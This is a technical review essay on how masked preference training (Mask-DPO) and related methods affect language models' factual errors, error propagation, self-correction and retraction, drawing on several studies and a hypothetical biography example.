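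A model's own false sentence has no such cause earlier in the text. After "Lena Tarvik was a marine chemist", the model could have written either birth year. Masking "She was born in 1948" treats the sentence as if the environment had supplied it, and $C$ is then no longer zero. The difference is also not luck, because the model generated the year and training could have made that year less likely.

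Even for text that comes from outside the model, Xiong and colleagues warn that their loss is biased if the text is random, as with replies from a human or another language model. They suggest training a separate model to estimate values and adding an estimate of $C$ to the margin. They show that, with probability at least 0.9, $C$ is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the value after each message. By the same logic, masking a sentence the model wrote should add little bias if the alternatives would have led to a similar value. This might be true of a slip in an aside, but probably not of an early mistake in a calculation.

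Masking tool output worked well in practice. Xiong and colleagues compared it with a version of DPO that also trained on the interpreter's messages. The table gives accuracy averaged over GSM8K's grade-school problems and MATH's competition problems.

| Model | DPO on all text | DPO with outputs masked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 62.5% | 64.9% |
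| Gemma-2-it-9B | 69.2% | 70.4% |

They attribute the difference to cases where bad code produces long, garbled messages, which the unmasked version trains the model to predict. These gains are not evidence for masking a model's own errors.

### Why masked text changes anyway

A masked sentence can still become more or less likely through the parameters it shares with the kept text. To see by how much, let $g_j$ be the gradient of the masked sentence's log-probability, and let $G_w$ and $G_l$ be the summed gradients of the kept chosen and kept rejected text. For a small step of size $\eta$,

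$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\text{sentence } j) \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-k)\,\big(\langle g_j, G_w\rangle - \langle g_j, G_l\rangle\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_j, G_w\rangle$ is positive when the parameter changes that favour the kept chosen text also favour the masked sentence. In plain DPO, a chosen sentence has an additional term, $\lVert g_j\rVert^2$, for the effect of its own gradient. This term is never negative, so it can only raise the sentence's probability. The mask removes this term, so the sentence's probability rises or falls with that of text that has similar gradients.

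Under Mask-DPO, the probability of masked text will often move in the right direction. If the rejected response says that Tarvik was born in 1946, that false sentence stays in the loss and training lowers its probability. The masked "1948" in the chosen response follows a similar prefix and makes a similar claim, so its probability may well fall too. But training on the rejected sentence could equally lower the probability of stating any birth year, including the right one.

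When the two responses open with the same sentence, the effect is direct. The sentence's terms cancel in plain DPO, but Mask-DPO masks only one copy. A true sentence stays only in the chosen sum, so training raises its probability, while a false one stays only in the rejected sum, so training lowers it. The model has only one probability for a given sentence after a given prompt, so masking the false copy in the chosen response doesn't prevent that drop.

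Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, did the same kind of calculation for whole responses under ordinary DPO. They call the result gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's probability depends on the other's gradient. The chosen response becomes more likely only if the inner product of the two gradients is smaller than the squared length of its own gradient, and the rejected response becomes less likely only if the inner product is smaller than the squared length of its own. The margin grows whether or not these conditions hold. In their experiments, the rejected response often had the longer gradient, and both responses became less likely.

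They also worked out where in a response this happens when the pair differs in one token in the middle. Suppose the chosen response is "She was born in 1951. She studied how seawater absorbs carbon dioxide", and the rejected one differs only in having 1948. In a simplified model, one DPO step leaves the probability of the words before the year unchanged, makes 1951 more likely, and makes the words after 1951 less likely. Those later words appear in both responses, so the chosen copy's gradient raises their probability and the rejected copy's gradient lowers it. The result assumes that the model gives these words a higher probability after the right year. Their lower probability in the rejected copy makes its gradient larger, so the decrease outweighs the increase.

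Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When the same words followed both labels, the chosen response became less likely, and the drop was larger when the shared text was longer. The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some of the shared words were almost perfectly aligned between the two responses.

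This is an argument for a truth mask. In the seawater example, Mask-DPO drops the true sentence from the rejected response and keeps it in the chosen one, which removes the downward push on it. Saini and colleagues found some evidence that masks can reduce entanglement in general. With the model's weights and the responses held fixed, masking frequent tokens made the chosen and rejected gradients less aligned at every checkpoint they measured. They do not claim this solves the problem, and their mask selects tokens by frequency, so the result may not carry over to masks based on truth.

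The probability of a masked sentence can also drift without the loss correcting it. DPO has no separate penalty on each token and restrains drift through the margin. If a chosen sentence becomes less likely, the margin shrinks, the multiplier grows, and the next step pushes harder to raise the sentence's probability. A masked sentence is left out of the margin, so the loss is the same whether "1948" has become ten times as likely or a tenth as likely.

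The equations in *Se-DPO* lead to the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues give each position its own penalty constant $\beta_t$, and the reward at that position equals $\beta_t$ times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prefix. A weight of zero on the log-ratio corresponds to $\beta_t = 0$, which means no penalty for leaving the reference at that position. (The loss that they go on to use weights each log-ratio by $\beta/\beta_t$, the inverse of what this equation implies.)

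The lack of restraint may partly explain the X-ray result from Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, whose masked loss did far better once they added a drift penalty on every token. Their experiment does not separate the effects of drift in the masked tokens from those of drift in the few tokens left in the loss.

### Measured changes outside the loss

Ordinary DPO provides the clearest demonstration that training changes the probability of text outside the loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss improves while the chosen responses become less likely. The lost probability can go to text that appears in neither the chosen nor the rejected response.

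The experiments used a single prompt per run and one-word answers, to rule out longer responses and conflicting examples as the cause. In one case, OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Among the words that gained most was "Yes", an unintended answer that appeared in neither training response.

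Razin and colleagues start their explanation from the vector that the network's last layer holds for each word. A training step that favours "No" over "Never" moves the model's internal state toward the difference between the two vectors. Because the words have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels, and what is left can point in a direction that has little to do with "No". Any word whose vector lies in that direction becomes more likely. For longer responses, the overlap between the model's internal states on the two responses also matters. A similarity score built from this overlap correctly ranked subsets of training data by how much likelihood displacement they caused. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict displacement.

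The effect can be large in realistic training. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop.

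Mask-DPO's pairs resemble these in that the chosen and rejected responses are both answers by the same model to the same question. Masking the true sentences in the rejected response removes some of the overlap. But an unmasked true sentence about a birth year and an unmasked false one can still be as similar as "No" and "Never", and the displaced probability might go to a third year that is also wrong.

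Related effects occur in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the others. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct answers often gain very little probability from this, and sometimes lose some, although the method penalizes only incorrect ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compared standard GRPO with a version that ignores all incorrect answers, and found that including them can limit the gains of correct ones. The comparison supports a causal reading because removing the penalty on incorrect answers changed the gains of correct ones. The paper proposes assessing the influence of individual tokens within incorrect answers rather than ignoring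 those answers altogether.

In both papers, however, the text that changed was still in the loss with a positive weight. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) comes closer to the masked case because it studies models that call search tools, with the tool's replies masked. Its theorem is that the probability of a correct action can stall or fall because of the incorrect actions, especially if the incorrect actions were improbable to begin with and have similar internal representations to the correct action. So masking the replies does not stop the model's own actions from affecting each other's probabilities. The theorem does not cover the probability of the masked replies.

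There still seems to be no direct measurement for masked text. It would compare the log-ratios of masked false sentences before and after training, ideally alongside a plain DPO run on the same pairs. The comparison would show whether errors like "1948" become rarer on their own once the mask stops the loss from rewarding them, or stay about as likely. It would take little extra compute, because a training run normally computes a log-probability for every token before the mask sets some of the terms to zero.

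## How models continue after an error without recovery training

In the Tarvik example, masking the wrong birth year backfired because the wrong year made later sentences worse. It is hard to tell from ordinary model output whether real errors do this. False sentences do cluster. In answers by GPT-3 that people had labelled sentence by sentence, *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) reports more false sentences after a false one than after a true one, and takes this as a sign that errors spread. But there are three possible explanations:

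- Premise: later text takes over the content of the error, by repeating it or reasoning from it. "She turned 32 in 1980" follows correctly from the wrong year.
- Quality: the error is a sign of low-quality text, and a model trained to predict text continues in the same vein. Even the sentence about seawater would then be more likely to be false.
- Difficulty: the error marks a question that the model finds hard. A model that doesn't know when Tarvik was born may not know what she studied either, and would get the next sentence wrong whatever came before it.

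The clustering is consistent with all three explanations, but under the difficulty explanation the error itself doesn't make the continuation worse. Researchers can test this by inserting an error into a text and comparing how the model continues with and without it. The question is the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain a difference. Separating the premise explanation from the quality explanation takes more care, and depends on the kind of error and on how the researcher scores the continuation.

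### One wrong number in a correct solution

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) collected step-by-step solutions to school maths problems from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and kept only the valid ones with correct answers. They then changed a number in each one, usually by 3 or less, deleted everything after it, and let the same model continue. They checked by hand that carrying the altered number forward would give a wrong final answer, so a correct answer meant the model had recovered.

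GPT-4's recovery rate depended on where the error was. If the altered number was a miscopy of one that appeared earlier, GPT-4 recovered in 95–99% of cases, depending on the set of problems. If the number was the result of a new calculation, it recovered in 74–79%, and if the solution had already used the wrong result a second time, in 26–54%. This supports the premise explanation, since GPT-4 recovered less often once other text relied on the error. However, two wrong numbers are also a stronger sign of poor text than one, so this result alone doesn't rule out the quality explanation.

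Two other tests count against the idea that errors simply prompt a model to write worse text, since typos and more obvious errors should then have reduced recovery. Replacing ten letters or other non-numerical characters before the error with random ones made all three models recover more often, with Claude 3 Opus going from 62–70% to over 98%. Adding 101 to a number instead of 1 also raised recovery in all three, with GPT-4 going from 73–79% to 94–100%. Both changes seem to have made the models more likely to correct the number.

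Models often recovered from an error without showing the correction. GPT-4 usually redid the calculation, stated the right value or pointed out the mistake. With the standard prompt, Claude 3 Opus did any of these in fewer than 5% of its continuations after a calculation error. When it recovered, it usually reached the right answer but left the wrong number in its solution.

### Self-conditioning in long tasks

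The best evidence for the quality explanation comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes how they gave models a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. In every turn, the model received one word, added its number to a running total, and reported the new total without writing out any reasoning. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy. They call this effect self-conditioning.

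A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Building on a wrong total therefore doesn't lower the score, so a wrong premise can't explain the drop. The additions are also equally hard in every condition. A model that went back to the true total would lose marks, but this is unlikely to explain the drop because, without written reasoning, even the largest models in the study couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn.

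Larger models were also affected. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so the length of the context was no longer a problem for them. They still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is stronger in larger models. Showing the model only the most recent turns improved its accuracy.

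The number of similar errors may explain why errors hurt here but typos and glaring errors helped in the maths problems. A single odd number stands out from an otherwise correct solution, whereas fifty wrong totals are repeated examples of how to answer wrongly. If so, the quality explanation should matter more for a biography in which most sentences are false than for one with a single error. Neither study tested this directly.

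Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or that the models may be working out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. The reasoning that the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

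### Wrong drafts and repeated answers

Reasoning protects a model much less when the error is a worked solution to the question it is answering. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks, using questions that strong models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each model answered once with only the question and once with a wrong draft in the prompt. When given the draft, it had to judge whether the draft was correct before writing its own solution. Another version of the prompt stated that the draft's answer was wrong. The table gives accuracy on 132 graduate-level science questions. Its last column covers only the runs in which the model judged the draft incorrect, and compares accuracy in those runs with the model's accuracy on the same questions without a draft.

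| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Change when the model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 32.1% | −19.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% | −9.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 27.1% | 38.2% | −12.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 54.9% | −12.1 points |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6% | 35.3% | 50.3% | +5.7 points |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 64.9% | −0.5 points |

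Much of the damage in the "wrong draft" column may come from models that accepted the draft. The last two columns are more surprising, because GPT-OSS-20B did far worse than with no draft even when it had correctly rejected the draft. The same happened on competition maths, where its accuracy on one set fell from 57.2% to 33.9%. Keeping only the runs with a correct verdict should, if anything, raise its measured accuracy. But Nemotron-32B rose from 80.4% to 85.7% on the same set, so some models can benefit from a rejected draft. The labelled condition also slightly inflates scores on multiple-choice questions, because the label rules out one option. On a general-knowledge test, it raised Nemotron-32B's accuracy from 67.2% without a draft to 80.3%.

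Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro only on competition maths, where one wrong draft lowered their scores by at most about six points.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and every solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, generally even when the model had judged the draft incorrect. The quality explanation predicts worse solutions, but not solutions with the same structure as the draft. Reusing the draft's approach is closer to the premise explanation, although the model no longer treats the draft as correct. This reuse may also be why Qwen3 models ignored wrong totals but not wrong drafts, since a wrong total contains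 no method to reuse.

Models also repeat wrong answers outright. To measure how often, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, inserted a wrong answer into a conversation as if the model had given it, repeated the exchange several times, and asked the question again. This cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a small set of geometry problems by an average of 37%.

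Seven smaller models answered multiple-choice science questions, with the inserted answer picked at random from the wrong options. When a model answered wrongly, it gave the inserted answer in 45–87% of cases after two repetitions and in 75–99% after ten. An even spread over the three wrong options would have given 33%.

These results don't fit the difficulty explanation well. A randomly chosen option is often not the mistake the model would have made by itself. A model's accuracy on a question before the insertion also had little correlation with its accuracy afterwards, although Nam and colleagues had expected hard questions to be the most vulnerable. Models got questions wrong that they had reliably solved before. The quality explanation doesn't fit well either, because inserted correct answers also made the models' choices more uniform. The models mostly seem to copy the answer they are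 shown, whether it is right or wrong. Still, ten identical exchanges in which nobody objects influence a model more strongly than one false sentence in a biography.

### The same error in the user's message and in the model's own text

A loss mask leaves the error in the model's own text, and models treat errors there differently. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. When the user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, a model typically objects. When its own reply begins with that claim, it may simply stop there. The test used 286 trivial questions and 1,761 maths problems with faulty solutions, and counted how often the model reached the right answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

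$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's text}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. For every 100 problems these models solved when the error was in the user's message, they solved only about 35 when it was in their own text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Gu and colleagues trained with Mask-DPO, the blind spot was between 83% and 97% on the three sets of problems. Masked training therefore started from a model that rarely corrected errors inserted in its own maths.

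The models corrected these errors when they came from the user, so difficulty is not the cause. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui suggests that the models rarely saw corrections in training. In the fine-tuning datasets for ordinary chat models, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while datasets written by reasoning models contain many. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training on examples of correction can shrink it in other models.

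In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) also found that it matters whose turn the text is in, but they got a different result for "Wait". They cut off failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, a model that reasons before answering, and added text prompting it to change course. Neither "Wait" nor an explicit instruction to try another way made much difference inside the model's own text, but the same instruction helped considerably in a new user message. The two studies' results for "Wait" may differ because reasoning models already write it so often that one more has little effect.

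### Errors that models make by themselves

Jeon and colleagues also measured recovery without inserting anything. They took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the share of continuations that end in the right answer estimates the prefix's value. In the attempts they show, this share is high at first, drops sharply at some point, and then stays low.

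The high share at the start means these problems were not simply too hard for the model. A sharp drop also fits the idea that one bad step can have a large negative advantage, which a loss mask would discard if it removed that step. But the curves don't show that an error caused the drop, and Jeon and colleagues say only that it may mark a branching point. Some decline is inevitable because they chose failed attempts, and a late cut leaves most of a wrong solution in place. The prefix and its continuation also shared a fixed token limit, so late cuts left less room to recover.

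Difficulty probably plays a larger part in natural errors than in inserted ones. Tsui took maths and factual errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them, and may not have known the right answers for the rest. The blind spot of 64.5% is therefore a poor guide to how many natural errors a model could fix if it noticed them.

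Mask-DPO masks errors that occur naturally in the model's own answers. A model that wrote "1948" may not know when Tarvik was born, in which case an explicit correction would be another guess. It can still write a true sentence about seawater next, because that sentence doesn't depend on the year.

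## What training on text after a masked error teaches

How Mask-DPO treats a sentence that follows a masked error depends only on which response contains the sentence and whether the annotator labels the sentence correct or false, not on the text before it.

The table lists the cases for Lena Tarvik, who was born in 1951. It adds the continuation "She turned 29 in 1980", which is true but doesn't fit a birth year of 1948.

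| Response | Year in Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Push on Sentence 3 | Habit this supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1948, masked | She studied how seawater absorbs carbon dioxide. | Up | Moving on to another truth |
| Chosen | 1948, masked | Correction: she was born in 1951, not 1948. | Up | Retracting the error |
| Chosen | 1948, masked | She turned 29 in 1980. | Up | Contradicting the error without saying so |
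| Chosen | 1948, masked | She turned 32 in 1980. | None | None |
| Rejected | 1951, masked | She turned 32 in 1980. | Down | Avoiding a first error |
| Rejected | 1948, pushed down | She turned 32 in 1980. | Down | Not building on an error |
| Rejected | Either | Any true sentence, including the correction | None | None |

These are the pushes from each sentence's own gradient, leaving aside drift through shared parameters.

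Mask-DPO never directly rewards the age computed from the wrong year, as long as the annotator catches the error. Plain DPO would reward it in a chosen answer. Plain DPO would also push down a correction in a rejected answer, while Mask-DPO leaves the correction out of the loss. But this means Mask-DPO doesn't reward the correction either, and most corrections probably occur in rejected answers because those contain the most errors.

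### Silent continuation and retraction

In a chosen answer, the seawater sentence (a silent continuation) and the explicit correction (a retraction) get the same coefficient. Both count as recovery, but only the correction tells the reader that 1948 is wrong.

Training of this kind teaches the model to say something true next. It does not favour retractions over other truths. In the exact solution behind DPO, if all true sentences earn the same reward and later sentences are set aside, they all grow by the same factor after a given prefix:

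$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{correction} \mid \text{prefix})}{\pi^*(\text{seawater} \mid \text{prefix})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correction} \mid \text{prefix})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{seawater} \mid \text{prefix})}$$

Suppose that after writing "1948" the model continues with a correction 2% of the time, another true sentence 48% of the time and a false one 50% of the time. If training cuts false continuations to 10% and keeps the ratio between the other two, corrections rise to 3.6% and other true sentences to 86.4%. The model then makes far fewer false statements after an error but still rarely corrects the error itself.

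Real training uses a limited sample, which can be worse for retractions. If no chosen answer contains a retraction, training doesn't directly raise the probability of one. That probability may even fall, since the probabilities of all continuations sum to one and the seawater sentence is becoming more likely.

The choice of pairs doesn't favor corrections either. An answer's score is its share of correct sentences, so the Tarvik answer scores two-thirds whether it ends in the correction or in the seawater sentence. A correction could raise the score indirectly by making later sentences more accurate, but any sentence with that effect would do the same.

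What this training teaches therefore depends a lot on how often the model already retracts its errors. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) measured this in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the one trained with Mask-DPO. They asked each model to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They kept wrong answers that contradicted the model's own replies to separate questions, such as where that politician was born, and had the model continue from each wrong answer. Llama retracted 26% of these answers on one dataset and 15% on another. The other two models retracted between 1.5% and 13%.

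Mask-DPO's samples probably contain some retractions, but it is hard to say how many. Llama often stopped right after its answer, and on the first dataset, adding the word "is" to make it continue raised retractions from 26% to 57%. On the second dataset, adding "is" had no effect. A biography always continues after an error, which might make retractions more likely, but many of its errors are ones the model can't recognize. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because they retract frequently, so a reasoning model would presumably produce more retractions for the loss to reward.

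To find out why models fail to retract, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate right from wrong answers to unrelated questions. The probe's output was a better predictor of whether the model would retract an answer than of whether the answer was correct. Shifting the activations toward "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and shifting them toward "right" nearly eliminated retractions. Retraction seems to depend on an internal signal that the last statement was false. Mask-DPO rewards the seawater sentence equally after 1948 and after 1951, so it puts little pressure on the model to sharpen that signal.

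Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama on right answers followed by "is the correct answer" and wrong answers followed by "is not the correct answer". Llama then retracted 85% of wrong answers on the first dataset and 90% on the second, and the probe's output tracked correctness more closely. The important difference from Mask-DPO is that the right continuation depended on whether the preceding statement was true.

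### Penalties for first errors

The rejected responses give good reason to doubt that rewarding good text after an error teaches the model that errors are acceptable. Gu and colleagues keep only pairs whose rejected response has a false sentence, so in every pair the loss penalizes one first error, which follows a prefix with no false sentences. First errors in chosen responses are masked, so the loss never directly rewards a first error unless the annotator mislabels it.

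The penalty may fall on a different error, though. If the chosen answer wrongly says 1948 and the rejected one gets the year right but the profession wrong, that pair does not directly discourage the model from saying 1948.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme version of the worry in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated school maths problems. Before each solution step, a program inserted, with a fixed probability, a wrong step followed by a marker meaning "go back". Accuracy on the hardest problems of one type rose from 78% after training on error-free solutions to 94% after training with an insertion probability of 50%.

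The models didn't learn to make mistakes habitually. With an insertion probability of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even without a loss mask on the wrong steps. At 50%, they went back two to four times, and masking reduced this. The mask hardly affected accuracy, which averaged 97.5% without it and 97.7% with it at the highest insertion probability.

This is reassuring, but the inserted errors were random, so no single wrong step was common. A model's own errors are not random. If it gives 1948 in most of its 32 answers, that wrong year is already more likely than the right one. Every inserted error was also followed by a retraction, so the experiment doesn't test training on responses that continue from an error without retracting it.

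Another of their results fits the view that Mask-DPO mostly strengthens corrections a model already makes. They took a model trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned a small number of added parameters on the solutions with corrections. Accuracy did not improve significantly, with or without a mask. Light fine-tuning was enough to detect errors with 99% accuracy, but correcting them required full fine-tuning on a large amount of data.

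### Labels that ignore the prefix

Suppose the chosen answer says "She was born in 1948. She turned 29 in 1980." The second sentence agrees with the reference document, so training makes it more likely, though an annotator that doesn't do the subtraction might label it unverifiable. The answer contradicts itself, and a reader who notices can't tell which sentence to trust. It still has a larger share of true sentences than an answer that gives her age as 32.

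The age of 32, by contrast, is false but follows from the sentence before it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls this an accumulation error, meaning a valid step that rests on a wrong premise. A native error is wrong by itself, like computing an age of 35 from a birth year of 1948. ANAH-v2 has no separate label for accumulation errors, so in a rejected answer Mask-DPO penalizes a correct subtraction from a wrong birth year as much as an incorrect subtraction.

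The model could lower the probability of "32" by relying less on its own earlier claims, which is the useful lesson, or by getting worse at subtraction. One pair isn't enough to determine which it learns. Over many pairs, training rewards correct subtractions from true premises, so serious damage to arithmetic seems unlikely. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy on competition maths fell by five points, but that could have many causes.

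Some labelling schemes do take the prefix into account. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a step after an earlier error if it only restates or organizes what has been established so far. A step that uses the error to reach a further conclusion counts as incorrect, but it inherits the original error's type. If a model wrongly hears a dog bark and later picks an answer because of it, the second step counts as a mistake about what is in the recording, not as bad reasoning. By this rule, "She turned 32 in 1980" would still be wrong, but the error would be traced to the birth year. A training method could then penalize Sentence 2 for the later harm it causes, whereas a mask on Sentence 2 leaves that harm unpenalized.

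Some factuality measures also use context when they extract claims. *VeriFact* (2025) checks whether a claim can stand alone, and its prompt includes "They reduce emissions" as an example of one that can't. Amatya and colleagues note that VeriScore was among the first measures to consider surrounding sentences when extracting claims. Using context this way would help with unclear references, but it would not settle whether a true sentence should get full credit when it contradicts the previous one without any acknowledgment.

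The missing context matters most for retractions that don't give a correction. An annotator using the prompts that Gu and colleagues wrote for ANAH-v2 would probably label "That was wrong" as a sentence with no facts, even when it retracts a true statement such as "She was born in 1951". Mask-DPO would then reward the retraction in chosen answers and never penalize it in rejected ones. A full correction is safer because it includes a year that the annotator can check.

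### DAgger and the states a learner reaches

Training on text after errors addresses an old problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) suggests that language models have the same problem, because they learn from correct text but have to continue from their own text, which can contain errors.

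*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much errors can compound. If a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert reaches, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With 10 steps and a 5% error rate, that is up to 5 mistakes, compared with 0.5 if errors did not compound.

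Their method, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in every state the learner reaches. It adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. The extra cost is then at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The factor $u$ is small when the expert can recover quickly. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

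In experiments with a kart-racing game, training on more laps by a human expert did not stop the learner from falling off the track, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner stopped falling off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck right up against one.

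Mask-DPO resembles DAgger in that it trains on prefixes the model wrote, including their errors. Deleting the errors from the training text would be like training a driving model only on an expert's laps. Gu and colleagues also found that the model's own answers make better training data than another model's, as one would expect from DAgger, although the result has other possible explanations.

When Mario is stuck, DAgger's expert demonstrates the jump, but Mask-DPO has no expert to demonstrate a correction. Its annotator only judges sentences the model wrote, so if no sampled answer retracts the 1948 error, the model gets no example of how to do it. Mask-DPO also samples its answers only once, before training, so its training data doesn't include any new errors the model starts to make as it changes.

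Unlike DAgger, Mask-DPO provides no correction for a masked error in a chosen answer. In DAgger, the expert labels every state, including the one just before the mistake. After "She was born in", the expert would supply "1951", and the learner would train on that as well as on how to continue from the wrong year, 1948.

The missing label would not be hard to get. The original annotations by Ji and colleagues include a corrected version of each hallucinated sentence, which is close to what DAgger's expert provides. ANAH-v2 outputs the facts it found, the relevant passages and a hallucination label, of which Mask-DPO uses only the label.

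### A model's own text as evidence

In DAgger's setting, a learner that could predict the expert perfectly would have little left to gain. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that remains even then. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and, following the pattern in the records, predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is one half.

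The model has mistaken its own guess for evidence. An expert's choice reveals where the prize is, but a random choice reveals nothing. Ortega and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator from causal inference, which marks an action as the model's own intervention. For the birth year, it gives

$$P(\text{born in 1948} \mid do(\text{write 1948})) = P(\text{born in 1948})$$

A model that gave a birth year of 1948 a 40% chance before writing it should still give it 40% afterwards. But most people who write down a birth year have looked it up, so a model trained on their text learns to treat a written year as nearly certain, and it then computes an age of 32 from 1948.

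On this account, training on true statements that follow the model's own errors correctly teaches it that its earlier sentences are weak evidence. Even after the model has mistakenly given a woman's birth year as 1948, "She turned 29 in 1980" is the right inference. It is a bad continuation because it contradicts the wrong year, which is still in the response. To be both accurate and consistent, the model has to retract that year.

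Their remedy resembles a loss mask in that the model's action stays in the context, but training does not reward or penalize it. The loss instead compares the model's prediction at that point with what an expert would have done. Mask-DPO makes no such comparison for its masked sentences. Ortega and colleagues explain that fixed recordings generally can't provide the expert's response, because the rest of a recording no longer fits once the model acts differently. Facts are easier because they don't depend on what the model wrote. Tarvik was born in 1951 either way, so a reference document could supply the right sentence.

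The analogy depends on the model lacking information that the expert had. If the context reveals where the prize is, the delusion disappears. Yang and Jia's models could state the relevant facts when asked separately, yet they rarely retracted their wrong answers, and the probe's readings suggest that they treated those answers as correct while writing them. This looks like the same delusion, but missing information can't explain it. The theory also doesn't predict Tsui's finding that models correct an error far more often in a user's message than in their own text.

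### Preventing errors and recovering from them

How much recovery is worth depends on how often the first error happens. Let Sentence 2 be false with probability $p$, and let Sentence 3 be true with probability $a$ after a truth and $b$ after an error. The expected number of true sentences among the two is

$$E = (1-p) + (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

With $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, this gives $0.7 + 0.56 + 0.15 = 1.41$.

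| Change | $p$ | $b$ | True sentences out of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Full recovery | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.50 |
| Fewer first errors | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.67 |

Full recovery, where an error no longer makes the next sentence any worse, gains 0.09 true sentences. Cutting first errors to 10% gains 0.26, and cutting them to about 23% would be enough to match full recovery. Preventing first errors can gain more because it corrects Sentence 2 as well as protecting Sentence 3.

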